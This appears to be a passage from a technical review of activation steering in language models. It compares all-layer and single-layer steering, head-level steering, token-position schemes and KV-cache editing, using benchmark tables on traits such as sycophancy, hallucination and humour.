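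The steering vectors were the same for every steered token. The table shows average trait scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination at a coherence of 80 and at the coherence that prompting achieves.

| Model | One layer, coherence 80 | All layers, coherence 80 | One layer, prompting's coherence | All layers, prompting's coherence | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.3 | 98.9 | 57.4 | 95.8 | 91.5 |
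| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 98.9 | 50.1 | 91.3 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 96.1 | 48.8 | 83.6 | 71.6 |

Steering at all layers did much better in every model. The gap was widest, at 35 to 41 points, when coherence was matched to that of prompting. At that level, all-layer steering also beat prompting in two of the three models. Heyman and Vandeputte tuned the strength of each method to reach the same coherence, so a larger total push can't explain the result, though it might explain the TopoSteer results. They saw the same pattern when they trained the vectors to make trait-showing responses more likely rather than to match the prompted activations. At coherence 80, steering with these vectors scored 10 to 27 points higher at all layers than at one.

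With all-layer steering, the activations stayed close to the prompted ones. This may explain the result, since later layers would have less to undo than after steering at a single layer.

However, all-layer steering with constant vectors was more prone to oversteering than a version whose strength varies from token to token. Oversteering happens when α is so high that the trait score falls along with coherence. One α multiplies the vectors at all layers, so even a small increase changes the activations at every layer, and these changes can compound. An engineer should therefore test smaller steps in α than for a single layer, and should not assume that a weak trait score means α is too low.

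#### What the comparison leaves open

These results are for trained vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte tested the ordinary difference in means at only one layer. With single-layer steering on the response tokens, training a vector to match the prompted activations raised the trait score at coherence 80 from 46.1 to 78.1 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 49.8 to 87.9 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, training made almost no difference (74.8 versus 73.5). Going from one trained layer to all layers then added 10 to 25 points. Adding an untrained difference in means at every layer may give much worse results, because no training removes the overlap.

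The single-layer method may also have been at a disadvantage because of how its layers were chosen. For two of the models, they came from Chen and colleagues' sweep, which had not used these trained vectors. For Llama-3.2-3B, which was not in that sweep, the method used layer 16 for every trait. A new sweep with the trained vectors could narrow the gap. All-layer steering also has far more numbers to fit, with 32 trained vectors in Llama-3.1-8B instead of one. It worked well on new questions, so it did not just memorise the training questions. Still, some of its advantage could come from this flexibility rather than from smaller pushes.

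In other tests by Heyman and Vandeputte, steering all layers also worked better than steering one, with exceptions. On AxBench, a set of 500 concepts, they scored responses from 0 to 2 on a combination of the concept's presence, fluency and relevance to the question. Steering all layers instead of one raised this score from 0.31 to 0.78 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.90 to 1.05 in Gemma-2-9B.

Results were more mixed for formatting instructions, such as writing without commas. With vectors trained to make correct responses more likely, four models followed 37% to 69% of instructions when steered at all layers, and only 11% to 19% when steered at one. When prompted instead, they followed 62% to 86%. Every method ran at α = 1, so these tests did not equalise coherence, which in Mistral-7B fell from 89 with one layer to 81 with all layers. With vectors trained to match the prompted activations, the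 models followed only 13% to 37% of instructions, even when steered at all layers. For several types of instruction, similar models trained on the same objective barely reduced their error, which suggests that one direction per layer can't reproduce everything a prompt does.

Training vectors to match a prompt also copies the prompt's side effects. If a prompt that asks for humour also makes the model flatter the user, the training rewards vectors that do both. Heyman and Vandeputte did not score off-target traits for the three personas, so high coherence is not evidence that the steering changed only the intended trait.

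### Whether the extra layers are worth it

Steering at several layers creates many combinations of strengths to test. Three layers with seven possible strengths each give 343 combinations, and testing each on 200 responses would take 68,600 in total. Fixing the ratios between the layers' strengths and varying only a common α cuts this to 1,400, but may miss a better ratio.

The layers can also interact. Suppose steering at layer 12 alone raises the trait score by 12 points, steering at layer 16 alone raises it by 10, and steering at both raises it by 30. Single-layer tests would not have predicted the extra 8 points. Effects on coherence can combine in the same way, so two steering strengths that are safe separately may not be safe together. When the first layer is a poor choice, adding its neighbour can make the result worse. In Qwen-3B, steering at LayerNavigator's first layer lowered the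 probability of the conscientious answer from 69% to 61%, and adding the second lowered it to 52%, close to guessing between two answers.

Side effects are harder to trace as well. An engineer who finds that a steered model has become too flattering can leave out one layer at a time, retuning α to restore the same coherence. If leaving out a layer doesn't lower the trait score, the engineer should drop it. With difference-in-means vectors, this test only requires generating more responses. Jointly trained vectors depend on each other, so the engineer would have to retrain the rest after removing one.

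All-layer steering is therefore most attractive to someone who can train the vectors and already has a prompt that brings out the trait well. With an ordinary difference-in-means vector, it is better to start from the best single layer and test whether spreading the steering helps. An engineer could compare steering at that layer alone, the same vector divided equally among that layer and its two neighbours, and separate vectors at those three layers with the overlap removed. Testing each option at seven strengths, with 200 responses per setting, would take 4,200 responses. This would allow all three to be compared at equal coherence, which none of the experiments with untrained vectors did.

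## Steering a few attention heads instead of the whole layer

Izawa and colleagues attribute the damage from residual-stream steering to information in the vector that is unrelated to the trait, such as facts, places, dates and whether a statement is true. They try to find the few attention heads that produce the trait and steer only those, instead of dividing the steering among layers.

### Finding the layer where the trait direction turns

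They first take a difference in means at the input and output of every attention block and every MLP, then compare the resulting directions by cosine similarity. The trait direction in the residual stream changes gradually in the early layers, turns sharply when one attention block adds its output, and then stays nearly constant up to the last layer. The turn comes at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

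Suppose the difference entering a layer is (2, 0) and the attention block adds (1, 6), giving (3, 6). This is a sharp turn, because the cosine similarity between (2, 0) and (3, 6) is only 0.45. If the next block adds (1, 1), the difference becomes (4, 7), and its similarity with (3, 6) is almost 1. A sharp turn therefore means that one block added a lot in a new direction and that nothing later outweighed it.

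The turn could reflect a general change in how the model processes text at that depth. To check, Izawa and colleagues averaged the activations for responses to 1,000 ordinary questions and looked for turns in the averages. Llama had none at the layers where the trait directions shifted. Qwen had a weaker version of the same pattern, so part of its turn may have little to do with traits.

They also steered the output of each block separately. Steering the attention output at layers 20 and 14 raised trait scores substantially, while steering MLP outputs had little effect. For hallucination in Qwen, layer 19 worked better than layer 20. These layers are consistent with the residual-stream sweeps, where *PERSONA* found layer 20 best in Qwen and Raj found layers 12 to 16 best in Llama 3.1.

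### Scoring the heads

A layer's attention output is a sum of contributions from its heads. Head i produces a short vector oᵢ, which the model multiplies by a matrix Wᵢ to get a vector as long as the residual stream. The score for a head is the dot product of its contribution to the trait with the whole attention block's trait vector:

sᵢ = ⟨ f(oᵢ)Wᵢ , f(A) ⟩

Here f takes the difference in means, and A is the attention output, the sum of all the oᵢWᵢ. Because f(A) is the sum of the heads' contributions, the scores add up to the squared length of f(A). A head's score divided by that total is its share of the trait vector, and this share can be negative.

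Suppose a layer has four heads, the first number tracks humour and the second tracks something unrelated:

| Head | Contribution | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 1) | 15 |
| B | (2, 0) | 8 |
| C | (0, 2) | 6 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −4 |
| Whole layer | (4, 3) | 25 |

Keeping only heads A and B gives the vector (5, 1). Raising the first number by 20 takes α = 5 with the whole layer's vector, which also adds 15 to the second number. With heads A and B, it takes α = 4, which adds only 4 to the second number.

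However, a head can also score highly by contributing unrelated content that is already part of the layer's vector. If head C contributed (0, 3), the layer's vector would be (4, 4). Head C would then score 12 and displace head B, which would still score 8, even though head C adds nothing to humour.

Heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama stood out for every trait. Cosine similarity picked out the same heads as the dot product, so they didn't score highly just because their output vectors were long. Steering any one of them at α = 7.5 raised trait scores, though the most effective head differed between traits. For hallucination in Qwen, Izawa and colleagues used three heads from layer 19 instead.

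### Five sites compared

They then compared five places to add a vector: the residual stream after the MLP, the residual stream after attention, the attention output, the three chosen heads, and those heads plus one or two that oppose the trait. They included the opposing heads because these might help keep the text coherent. They amplified each of six traits under a neutral system prompt and suppressed it under one written to elicit it.

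The three heads had the best averaged frontier score in 11 of the 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The table shows three of the conditions, all for amplification. "Loser" is a persona that acts helpless.

| Site | Humour, Qwen | Loser, Llama | Hallucination, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream after MLP | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
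| Attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Three heads plus opposing heads | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

The gain is large for humour and small for the loser persona. Suppression gave more consistent results. In Llama, steering the heads worked best for suppressing all six traits, scoring 91.5 for sycophancy compared with 65.2 for the residual stream after attention. In Qwen, the sycophancy gap was much smaller, at 91.4 versus 87.4.

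The three exceptions in Llama were the safety-related traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) when amplified. Steering the residual stream after attention worked best for these, and steering the heads came second. When Izawa and colleagues base the score on the lower edge of each curve instead of the upper edge, steering the heads works best for evil and sycophancy, falls narrowly behind for the loser persona, and is still behind for hallucination. Hallucination in Llama is therefore the only clear case against steering the heads.

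Steering heads can also harm general ability more than steering the residual stream does. This sometimes happened on MMLU and IFEval when amplifying safety-related traits. The paper's chart captions describe it as the pattern for amplification in general, so it may not be limited to harmful traits. Steering heads kept perplexity lower in most cases. Someone who wants a funnier model should therefore test knowledge and instruction-following even if the text stays coherent.

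### What the comparison isolates

In Qwen and Llama, adding vectors to heads in one layer is mathematically the same as adding one vector to the residual stream just after attention. If S is the set of chosen heads, then

Σ (oᵢ + αf(oᵢ))Wᵢ = Σ oᵢWᵢ + α Σ f(oᵢ)Wᵢ, with i in S

The last term is a fixed vector added directly to the residual stream, as it is when steering the attention output. Steering at four of the five sites (all except the residual stream after the MLP) therefore adds a vector at the same point, and only the vector differs. This makes head steering a way of cleaning the vector, much like Azizi and colleagues' removal of sharp directions.

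Comparing two of the vectors also tests the original hypothesis that material from earlier layers causes the damage. The vector for the residual stream after attention contains everything that earlier layers contributed, while the vector for the attention output contains only what this layer's attention adds. If the hypothesis were right, the attention output vector should do much better. For humour in Qwen, it scored 28.9, compared with 29.6 for the residual stream vector, and for hallucination in Llama it did far worse. The large gain in Qwen came only when Izawa and colleagues dropped the other heads in the same layer. The results support removing harmful material from the vector, but most of that material seems to come from other heads in the same layer, not from earlier layers.

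Head steering doesn't protect the later layers either, since they all receive the vector. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that in Gemma 2 2B, a refusal vector that represents the concept well in some attention heads can make others represent its opposite. A cleaner vector might reduce this effect, but it would still pass through the same heads.

#### Whether the residual stream had its best layer

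Izawa and colleagues steered all five sites at the layer where steering the attention output worked best, which was layer 20 in Qwen (layer 19 for hallucination) and layer 14 in Llama. But when they measured damage from residual steering earlier in the paper, they used the layers that Chen and colleagues recommend, which are layer 20 in Qwen (layer 16 for hallucination) and layer 16 in Llama.

Residual-stream steering used the recommended layer for five of the six traits in Qwen, including humour. It was applied three layers later than recommended for hallucination in Qwen, and two layers earlier than recommended in Llama. The recommended layers may not be the best ones, since they come from a search of every fourth layer and Raj's sweep of the same Qwen model favoured layers 17 to 19. A different layer seems unlikely to close the gap between 17.8 and 60.7, but it could reverse some of the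 smaller gaps.

The choice of strengths may also have favoured the heads. Every site was tested at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and so on, but trait scores rose more slowly with α when only a few heads received the vector, so more of the heads' tested settings would produce coherent text. For example, residual steering might give a trait score of 10 at α = 1.0 with coherence 92, and 45 at α = 1.5 with coherence 79. The frontier score excludes the second setting because its coherence is below 80. If α = 1.4 would have given a trait score of 38 at coherence 82, residual steering looks much worse than it is. Testing it at smaller steps would fix this.

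### Other ways of choosing heads

Li and colleagues had already steered individual heads in 2023, when they introduced Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) to make LLaMA models more truthful. ITI trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each head's output at the last token. It then steers the heads whose probes most accurately distinguish true answers from false ones. These heads can be in any layer.

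A head that lets a probe detect a trait may have little influence on whether the model shows it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compares heads chosen for how well they separate examples with heads chosen because steering them shifts the model's attention in harmful ways. Steering the second group changed answers on TruthfulQA more, but it also reduced general ability more. So the most effective heads may be among the most damaging, as with the most effective layers.

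#### Traits that spread over a long response

Sycophancy or a poetic style shows across many tokens, so a test on one token can miss it. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose heads by their effect on whole responses. They write pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "I love this haiku" and "I hate this haiku", and record the model's response to each. They then run the first prompt, replace one head's output with its output for the second, and compute

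effect = log p(second response) − log p(first response)

A large value means this head alone makes the second response more likely. They rank the heads in all layers and steer the top few per cent.

The table shows average success with a difference in means in Qwen-14B. In the sycophancy task, success means a more critical response.

| Task | Heads chosen by effect | ITI's probes | Random heads |
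| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Verse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Choosing heads by effect did best, but random heads also worked well for sycophancy. These averages cover ten strengths and twelve shares of heads, including 100%, where every method steers the same heads. They therefore understate how much selection matters when only a few heads are steered. Probes did better in some cases, such as refusal in OLMo-13B (0.58 versus 0.55). The comparison includes only methods that steer heads, so it can't show whether steering heads works better than steering the residual stream.

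Testing each head separately in a model with 1,024 heads takes 1,024 modified runs per pair of prompts, or 51,200 for the 50 pairs in each task. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues got similar results from a linear approximation that takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. The dot-product score used by Izawa and colleagues requires no modified runs, but it measures only how a head's output lines up with the layer's vector, not what the model then writes.

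#### Direct comparisons on sycophancy

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) compared steering attention heads with steering the residual stream and MLPs in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked two small models factual questions, then challenged the answers with phrases such as "are you sure?". They steered with directions from linear probes instead of differences in means. The table shows how often the model's second answer was correct.

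| Model | Unsteered | Heads | Residual stream | MLP | Prompt to stay truthful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 42.6% | 53.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.2% | 49.3% | 39.0% | 39.8% | 48.2% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, although a prompt came close in Llama. Accuracy on the first answer barely changed, so steering the heads didn't make the models much worse at the questions. But Genadi and colleagues searched over both the number of heads and the steering strength, and they steered heads from several layers at once, while their main tests of the residual stream steered one layer at a time. Some of the advantage may come from spreading the steering across layers rather than from using heads.

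A less favourable result comes from Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *LocUS*, who tested the method from Izawa and colleagues on three other instruction-tuned models. They compared it with ITI, with a difference in means added at every layer, and with their own method, LocUS. These are the sycophancy scores after steering against the trait, so lower is better:

| Model | Unsteered | Every layer | Izawa and colleagues' heads | ITI | LocUS |
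| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 66.5 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 58.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 57.0 | 41.5 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.9 |
| Llama-8B | 80.9 | 82.5 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 83.8 |

The three-head method hardly changed sycophancy in any model. However, Tallini and colleagues used only its published range of strengths, and perplexity barely changed from its unsteered level, so they could probably have steered harder. The test shows that the published strengths don't carry over to other models, but it doesn't compare the methods at equal output quality. The Llama result is harder to reconcile with the near-complete suppression that Izawa and colleagues report. No method worked on Llama in this test, which suggests that the prompts or examples were part of the problem.

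LocUS starts from a list of words linked to the trait. It approximates each head's output using the directions that make the model predict those words, and picks the heads where the approximation is unusually close compared with the rest of the model, typically 30 to 50 across all layers. It then restricts each head's steering vector to those directions. Tallini and colleagues argue that choosing heads isn't enough because a difference in means within a head can still contain unrelated content, just as head A in the toy example still adds 1 to the second number.

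LocUS also did more damage. In DeepSeek, it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.7 to 20.4, while no other method in the table exceeded 11.4. Steering the chosen heads without the restriction to word directions gave a sycophancy score of 31.5 at a perplexity of 12.7. The restriction lowered the score further to 14.9, but this may be because it made the steering stronger, not because the vector isolated sycophancy better. LocUS also needs a trait that shows in word choice, so it suits toxicity better than subtle flattery.

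### What head access requires

To build a head vector, an engineer needs the model's weights and internal activations. Most software joins the heads' outputs into one vector before multiplying by the output matrix, so the engineer records that vector and cuts it into equal pieces, one per head. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 32 heads outputs 128 numbers. Groups of heads in this model share keys and values, but each head has its own output, so the engineer can steer one head without steering the others in its group.

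Steering the model afterwards can be simpler, because for heads in a single layer the engineer can compute the sum of f(oᵢ)Wᵢ once and add it to the residual stream after attention. Heads spread over several layers need one vector per layer. If the software only allows changes at the end of a layer, the result won't be quite the same, because the vector skips that layer's MLP. The shortcut also fails in models such as Gemma 3, which rescale the attention output before adding it to the stream.

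Finding the layer is also less automatic in some larger models. Gemma-3-12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had no single clear turn, so the engineer would have to steer each attention layer to find good candidates.

Copying head numbers from a paper is risky even for the same model. The heads that Izawa and colleagues list for Llama include both 0 and 32, but a layer with 32 heads is numbered either 0 to 31 or 1 to 32, so it can't have both. Recomputing the scores requires only the examples already used to make the vector, and it shows whether the same three heads stand out.

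## Steering the prompt only or the response as well

Besides choosing a layer or heads, an engineer has to decide which tokens receive the vector. The table lists the main options and the number of tokens each one steers, for a 50-token prompt and a 200-token response.

| Scheme | Tokens that receive the vector | Steered tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last-token steering | The final prompt token | 1 |
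| Prompt-only steering | Every prompt token, or a chosen few | Up to 50 |
| Response-only steering | Every generated token | 200 |
| Full-sequence steering | Every prompt token and every generated token | 250 |

Steering only at response tokens can't influence the first token of the response, because the model predicts that token from the activations at the last prompt token. The first token can matter a lot for sycophancy, since an answer that opens with "Yes" will probably go on to agree. To influence it, an engineer has to steer at the last prompt token too.

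A steering strength is also hard to interpret without knowing which token positions it applies to. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained some vectors for four prompt tokens and others for the full sequence. The full-sequence vectors mostly had lengths below 10, while the prompt-only vectors had lengths from 10 to about 40. These lengths are consistent with each token needing a bigger push when fewer tokens are steered, though the size of the push also depends on the α that multiplies each vector.

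### How a steered prompt affects the response

A steered prompt token affects the response through its keys and values in the KV cache. Take a single attention head, and suppose that steering shifts the value of each steered token by δ and leaves the keys alone. The head's output at a response token then shifts by

(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k) × δ

where w₁ to w_k are the shares of attention that go to the k steered tokens. If four steered tokens each get 5% of the attention, the head passes on a fifth of δ. Steering the response token directly doesn't depend on these shares, because the whole vector goes into that token's own residual stream.

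The share of attention that goes to steered prompt tokens tends to shrink as the text gets longer. If a head spread its attention evenly, four steered tokens would get 20% at the end of a 20-token prompt, about 3% after 100 more tokens of response, and only 0.4% at the end of a 1,000-token prompt. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, and steering also changes the keys, which can raise or lower the attention those tokens get. The response can also keep the effect going, since a model that has started with a joke will probably continue in the same tone. Still, the calculation suggests that steering a few prompt tokens could fail on long prompts.

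Steering every prompt token avoids this problem, because the number of steered tokens grows with the prompt. But it also changes the activations at the question's tokens, which the model needs to answer the question.

### Four prompt tokens compared with the full sequence

Bao and colleagues compared position schemes on concepts from AxBench, the benchmark that Heyman and Vandeputte also used. A typical concept is "references to nighttime or nocturnal themes". For each concept, they took 72 ordinary instructions and had GPT-4o-mini write responses that included the concept. They then added a vector at the chosen positions in one middle layer and trained it to make those responses more likely. They trained the steering strength α together with the vector, so there was no need to search for it afterwards.

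The overall AxBench score is the harmonic mean of a judge's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, each from 0 to 2, so one low rating lowers it sharply. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1. The table gives the best overall score for each scheme over ten concepts per model, with the best concept score in brackets.

| Steered positions | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
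| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full sequence | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.97) |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.77 (1.03) | 1.08 (1.24) |
| First two and last two | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |

Steering the first two and last two prompt tokens gave the best overall score in every model. Steering the whole prompt gave the highest concept scores but the lowest overall scores (tied for lowest in Gemma-2-9B). Each scheme had its own trained vectors, so whole-prompt steering could have brought out the concept more than steering the prompt and response together because its vectors were stronger. Bao and colleagues also picked the best concept score and the best overall score separately from many training settings, so the two scores in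 a cell can come from different vectors. The vector that reached a concept score of 1.58 may therefore have produced worse text than the overall score of 0.88 suggests.

In Gemma, the four steered tokens all belong to the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each user message. The first two mark the start of the text and the start of the user's turn, and the last two are the word "model" and a line break. None of the user's own words receives the vector, which may be why this scheme does less damage than steering the whole prompt. The first two tokens can't attend to later tokens, so their steered keys and values are the same for every prompt, and an engineer could compute them once and reuse them.

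The four-token scheme was the best of nine small sets of positions tested on only ten concepts, so its lead was probably partly luck. Its lead was smaller in a larger test. Over 500 concepts, it scored 0.76 against 0.74 for the full sequence in Gemma-2-2B, and 0.86 against 0.82 in Gemma-2-9B. Over 100 concepts in Qwen, it scored 1.05 against 0.92. The standard deviation between concepts was nearly 0.4, so chance could easily explain the gap in Gemma-2-2B, but the gap in Qwen is more convincing. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.08 in Gemma-2-9B and 1.06 in Qwen, at least as good as either kind of steering.

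Saving computation is a poor reason to steer only four tokens. Bao and colleagues point out that this takes 1/37 of the computation of steering all 148 tokens of a typical exchange, but they also estimate that steering the full sequence adds only about 0.00003% to Llama-2-7B's computation.

### Mathematical ability and long prompts

The schemes differed far more on tinyGSM8K, a small version of the GSM8K school maths test. Bao and colleagues gave the models five worked examples before each question, which made the prompts about 1,000 tokens long. They averaged the results over 50 concepts and also rated how well each concept showed up in the maths answers. "Four tokens" in the table means the first two and last two tokens of the prompt.

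| Measure | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, unsteered | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy, prompt asks for the concept | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Accuracy, full sequence | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Accuracy, four tokens | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Concept score, full sequence | 1.18 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Concept score, four tokens | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

Full-sequence steering left the models almost unable to solve these problems. The comparison isn't quite fair in the Gemma models, because steering four tokens had a much weaker effect on such long prompts (the concept score was only 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B), which explains some of the accuracy it preserved. The paper's best evidence for prompt-only steering comes from Qwen, where the two schemes produced equal concept scores but accuracy was 78.2% with four tokens and 6.6% with the full sequence.

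It is unclear why the effect persisted with long prompts in Qwen but not in Gemma. Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's greater size and ability, but Qwen also comes from a different model family, and they tested only one model of that size.

The marking probably exaggerates the losses a little. Some concepts involve program code, and a steered model sometimes answered a maths problem with a correct program instead of a number, which Bao and colleagues counted as wrong. This affects both schemes, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points.

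The gap was narrower on a small version of MMLU, where Qwen's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 41.1% with full-sequence steering and to 58.4% with four tokens. Full-sequence steering probably harmed maths more because a maths problem needs several correct steps in a row, and the steering disturbs the model at each of them.

#### Full-sequence steering at lower strengths

Steering too hard also causes part of the collapse. When Bao and colleagues halved the strength of full-sequence steering, Qwen's accuracy on the maths test was 82.0%, higher than with the four-token scheme at full strength. They didn't report how strongly the concept showed in ordinary responses at half strength, so we can't tell from this result which scheme is better.

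But they did test lower strengths on prompts that told the model to avoid the concept. The table shows Qwen's overall steering score on these prompts next to accuracy on the maths test.

| Steering | Score when told to avoid the concept | Maths accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full sequence, full strength | 0.91 | 6.6% |
| Full sequence, 80% strength | 0.67 | 32.7% |
| Full sequence, half strength | 0.15 | 82.0% |
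| Four tokens | 0.71 | 78.2% |

At 80% strength, full-sequence steering overrode the instruction about as well as the four-token scheme did, but the model was less than half as accurate as under that scheme. The Gemma models showed a similar pattern on the maths test. Prompt-only steering therefore seems to have an advantage, at least when the steering has to work against the prompt. Full-sequence steering can still produce the strongest resistance to such prompts, but it greatly reduces the model's ability.

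Bao and colleagues examined attention patterns in Gemma-2-2B to find out why full-sequence steering makes the model worse at following the question. They steered it towards "references to specific dates and publication information" and asked how to make a cake. Under full-sequence steering, three of the eight heads in the layer just above the steered one put most of their attention on the start-of-text marker and almost none on the words of the instruction. Steering four prompt tokens left the patterns close to normal. This could explain the problem, but they tested only one layer, one concept and one prompt.

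### Topics may behave differently from traits

Bao and colleagues steered towards topics and types of content, such as biochemical terms or constructs in programming languages. They expect the method to work for traits too, because traits are easier to steer. They point out that a difference in means works well for traits but poorly on AxBench, where it scores about 0.3. But those results come from steering that includes the response, so they don't show that steering at only four prompt tokens would keep a model humorous or humble for several paragraphs.

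A topic may also need less sustained steering than a trait. A response can satisfy "references to nighttime" with a few mentions, while a sarcastic or apathetic tone has to last throughout. For sycophancy, steering the prompt could be enough if processing the user's claim already determines whether the model agrees. Otherwise, the response may need steering too.

#### Adding the question to response steering

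Heyman and Vandeputte tested traits, but they compared response-only steering with steering both the question and the response. They trained a separate vector for each scheme, either to make trait-showing responses more likely or to match the activations that a prompt asking for the trait produces. The table shows average trait scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination when they apply the same vector to every steered token at one layer.

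| Model and training goal | Response only, coherence 80 | Question and response, coherence 80 | Response only, prompting's coherence | Question and response, prompting's coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, likely responses | 64.8 | 72.5 | 43.8 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, matched activations | 78.1 | 79.3 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, likely responses | 87.7 | 88.4 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
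| Llama-3.1-8B, matched activations | 87.9 | 89.0 | 51.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, likely responses | 70.9 | 69.5 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, matched activations | 73.5 | 71.6 | 50.5 | 48.8 |

They conclude that the schemes did not differ substantially, and most of the gaps are under 2.5 points. The exception is a gap of 7.7 points in Llama-3.2-3B, which disappears at the stricter coherence level. In Qwen, response-only steering scored slightly higher in every comparison. The scores are averages over three traits, so a scheme could still help one trait and hurt another.

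These results and those of Bao and colleagues could both hold for the same model, because the two papers tested different changes. Heyman and Vandeputte steered the question in addition to the response, while Bao and colleagues stopped steering the response. When every response token already receives the vector, steering the question too may make no difference, especially once the engineer has lowered α to restore coherence. But Heyman and Vandeputte didn't test prompt-only steering, so their table doesn't show whether it would preserve coherence better for traits. They also tested the ordinary difference in means on the response alone.

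Wicaksana and colleagues gained a lot from steering the prompt as well as the response, but they steered at every layer, which is a far larger intervention than also steering the question at one layer. In single-layer trait steering, leaving the question unsteered seems to weaken the effect only slightly, and it doesn't change how the model processes the question. In a longer conversation, however, earlier steered responses become part of the prompt, and the effect can build up over several turns.

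### Editing the KV cache once

All the schemes so far add the vector to the residual stream. An engineer can also let the model read the prompt normally and then change the stored keys and values before the response begins. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* does this at one prompt token, in every layer:

K* = K + c_k S_k

V* = V + c_v S_v

K and V are the stored key and value, and c_k and c_v are steering strengths. S_k and S_v are differences in means, computed from keys and values instead of residual-stream activations. To encourage step-by-step reasoning, the researchers compared prompts whose worked examples included the reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only the answers. They took the difference at the last prompt token.

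The model stores the last prompt token's keys and values in the same step in which it predicts the first response token, so editing them afterwards cannot affect that first token. The researchers therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt. The model processes the original prompt, the program edits the cache at that prompt's last token, and the model then processes the line break using the edited cache. This way, the first response token can reflect the change.

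The paper argues that this avoids the amplification it attributes to activation steering. Editing the stored value at layer 10 doesn't change the stored value at layer 11, because the model has already computed it. That holds for the edited token, but each new token attends to an edited cache at every layer, and the changes accumulate in its residual stream. Its own keys and values then carry them to later tokens, so the effect can still grow even though the engineer adds nothing more during generation.

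The published results cover reasoning, not traits. Across six small models and four benchmarks, cache steering was more accurate than ordinary activation steering in 19 of the 24 combinations and more accurate than no steering in 20. Many of the differences were about one percentage point. The largest gain over no steering was for Llama-3.2-3B on the ARC-Challenge science questions, where accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3%. The same model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.5% to 67.2%.

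Bao and colleagues tried cache steering on ten AxBench concepts in Qwen2.5-32B, and it scored 0.18, compared with 0.92 for full-sequence steering. However, they used one pair of strengths that had worked for other models on reasoning tasks, without tuning it for this model. The vectors they compared it with were trained on 72 examples, with a search for good training settings. Cache steering might do better if it were tuned as carefully, and it would be worth including in a test on traits because it needs no training.

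### Whether to extract the vector where it will be applied

A difference-in-means vector usually comes from response tokens. Bao and colleagues argue that it can't simply be reused to steer only the prompt, because prompt-only and full-sequence steering work by different mechanisms and need different directions. They add that moving the vector would also require a new search for the right strength.

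Having to find a new strength is more an inconvenience than an obstacle. Bao and colleagues found that the vectors trained for four prompt tokens and for the full sequence had cosine similarities below 0.25, while vectors trained for the same positions with two different training goals had similarities above 0.5. But all of these were trained vectors, and they didn't test a difference in means on the prompt. Different directions can also have similar effects. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors for all layers at once, two of their methods produced vectors with low similarity even at layers where the resulting activations were close to the same target.

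There is a simpler reason why a difference in means can't match their scheme exactly. The model computes the first token's activation without seeing anything that follows. If every example starts with the same template token, that activation is the same whether or not the rest of the text shows the trait, and the difference in means there is

v = h − h = 0

The difference is also zero at each later token until the examples start to differ. An engineer who wants to steer the opening template tokens therefore has to train a vector or use one from another position. When two examples share the whole prompt and differ only in the response, as with the answer letters that Panickssery and colleagues used, the difference is zero at every prompt token.

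The last prompt token is more promising. If the examples have different system prompts, its activation can reflect both the instruction and what the model is about to write. But a token whose activation predicts the output well can still be a poor place to steer. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions. In most models, a classifier could predict the correct answer's position more accurately from the last token of the question than from earlier ones. The researchers then steered one token of the question in Llama-3.2-3B before it wrote the options, trying to move the correct answer from A to B. Steering the second-to-last token with a difference in means moved the answer in over 22% of 200 cases at the best layer. At the last token, the effect was weaker and erratic.

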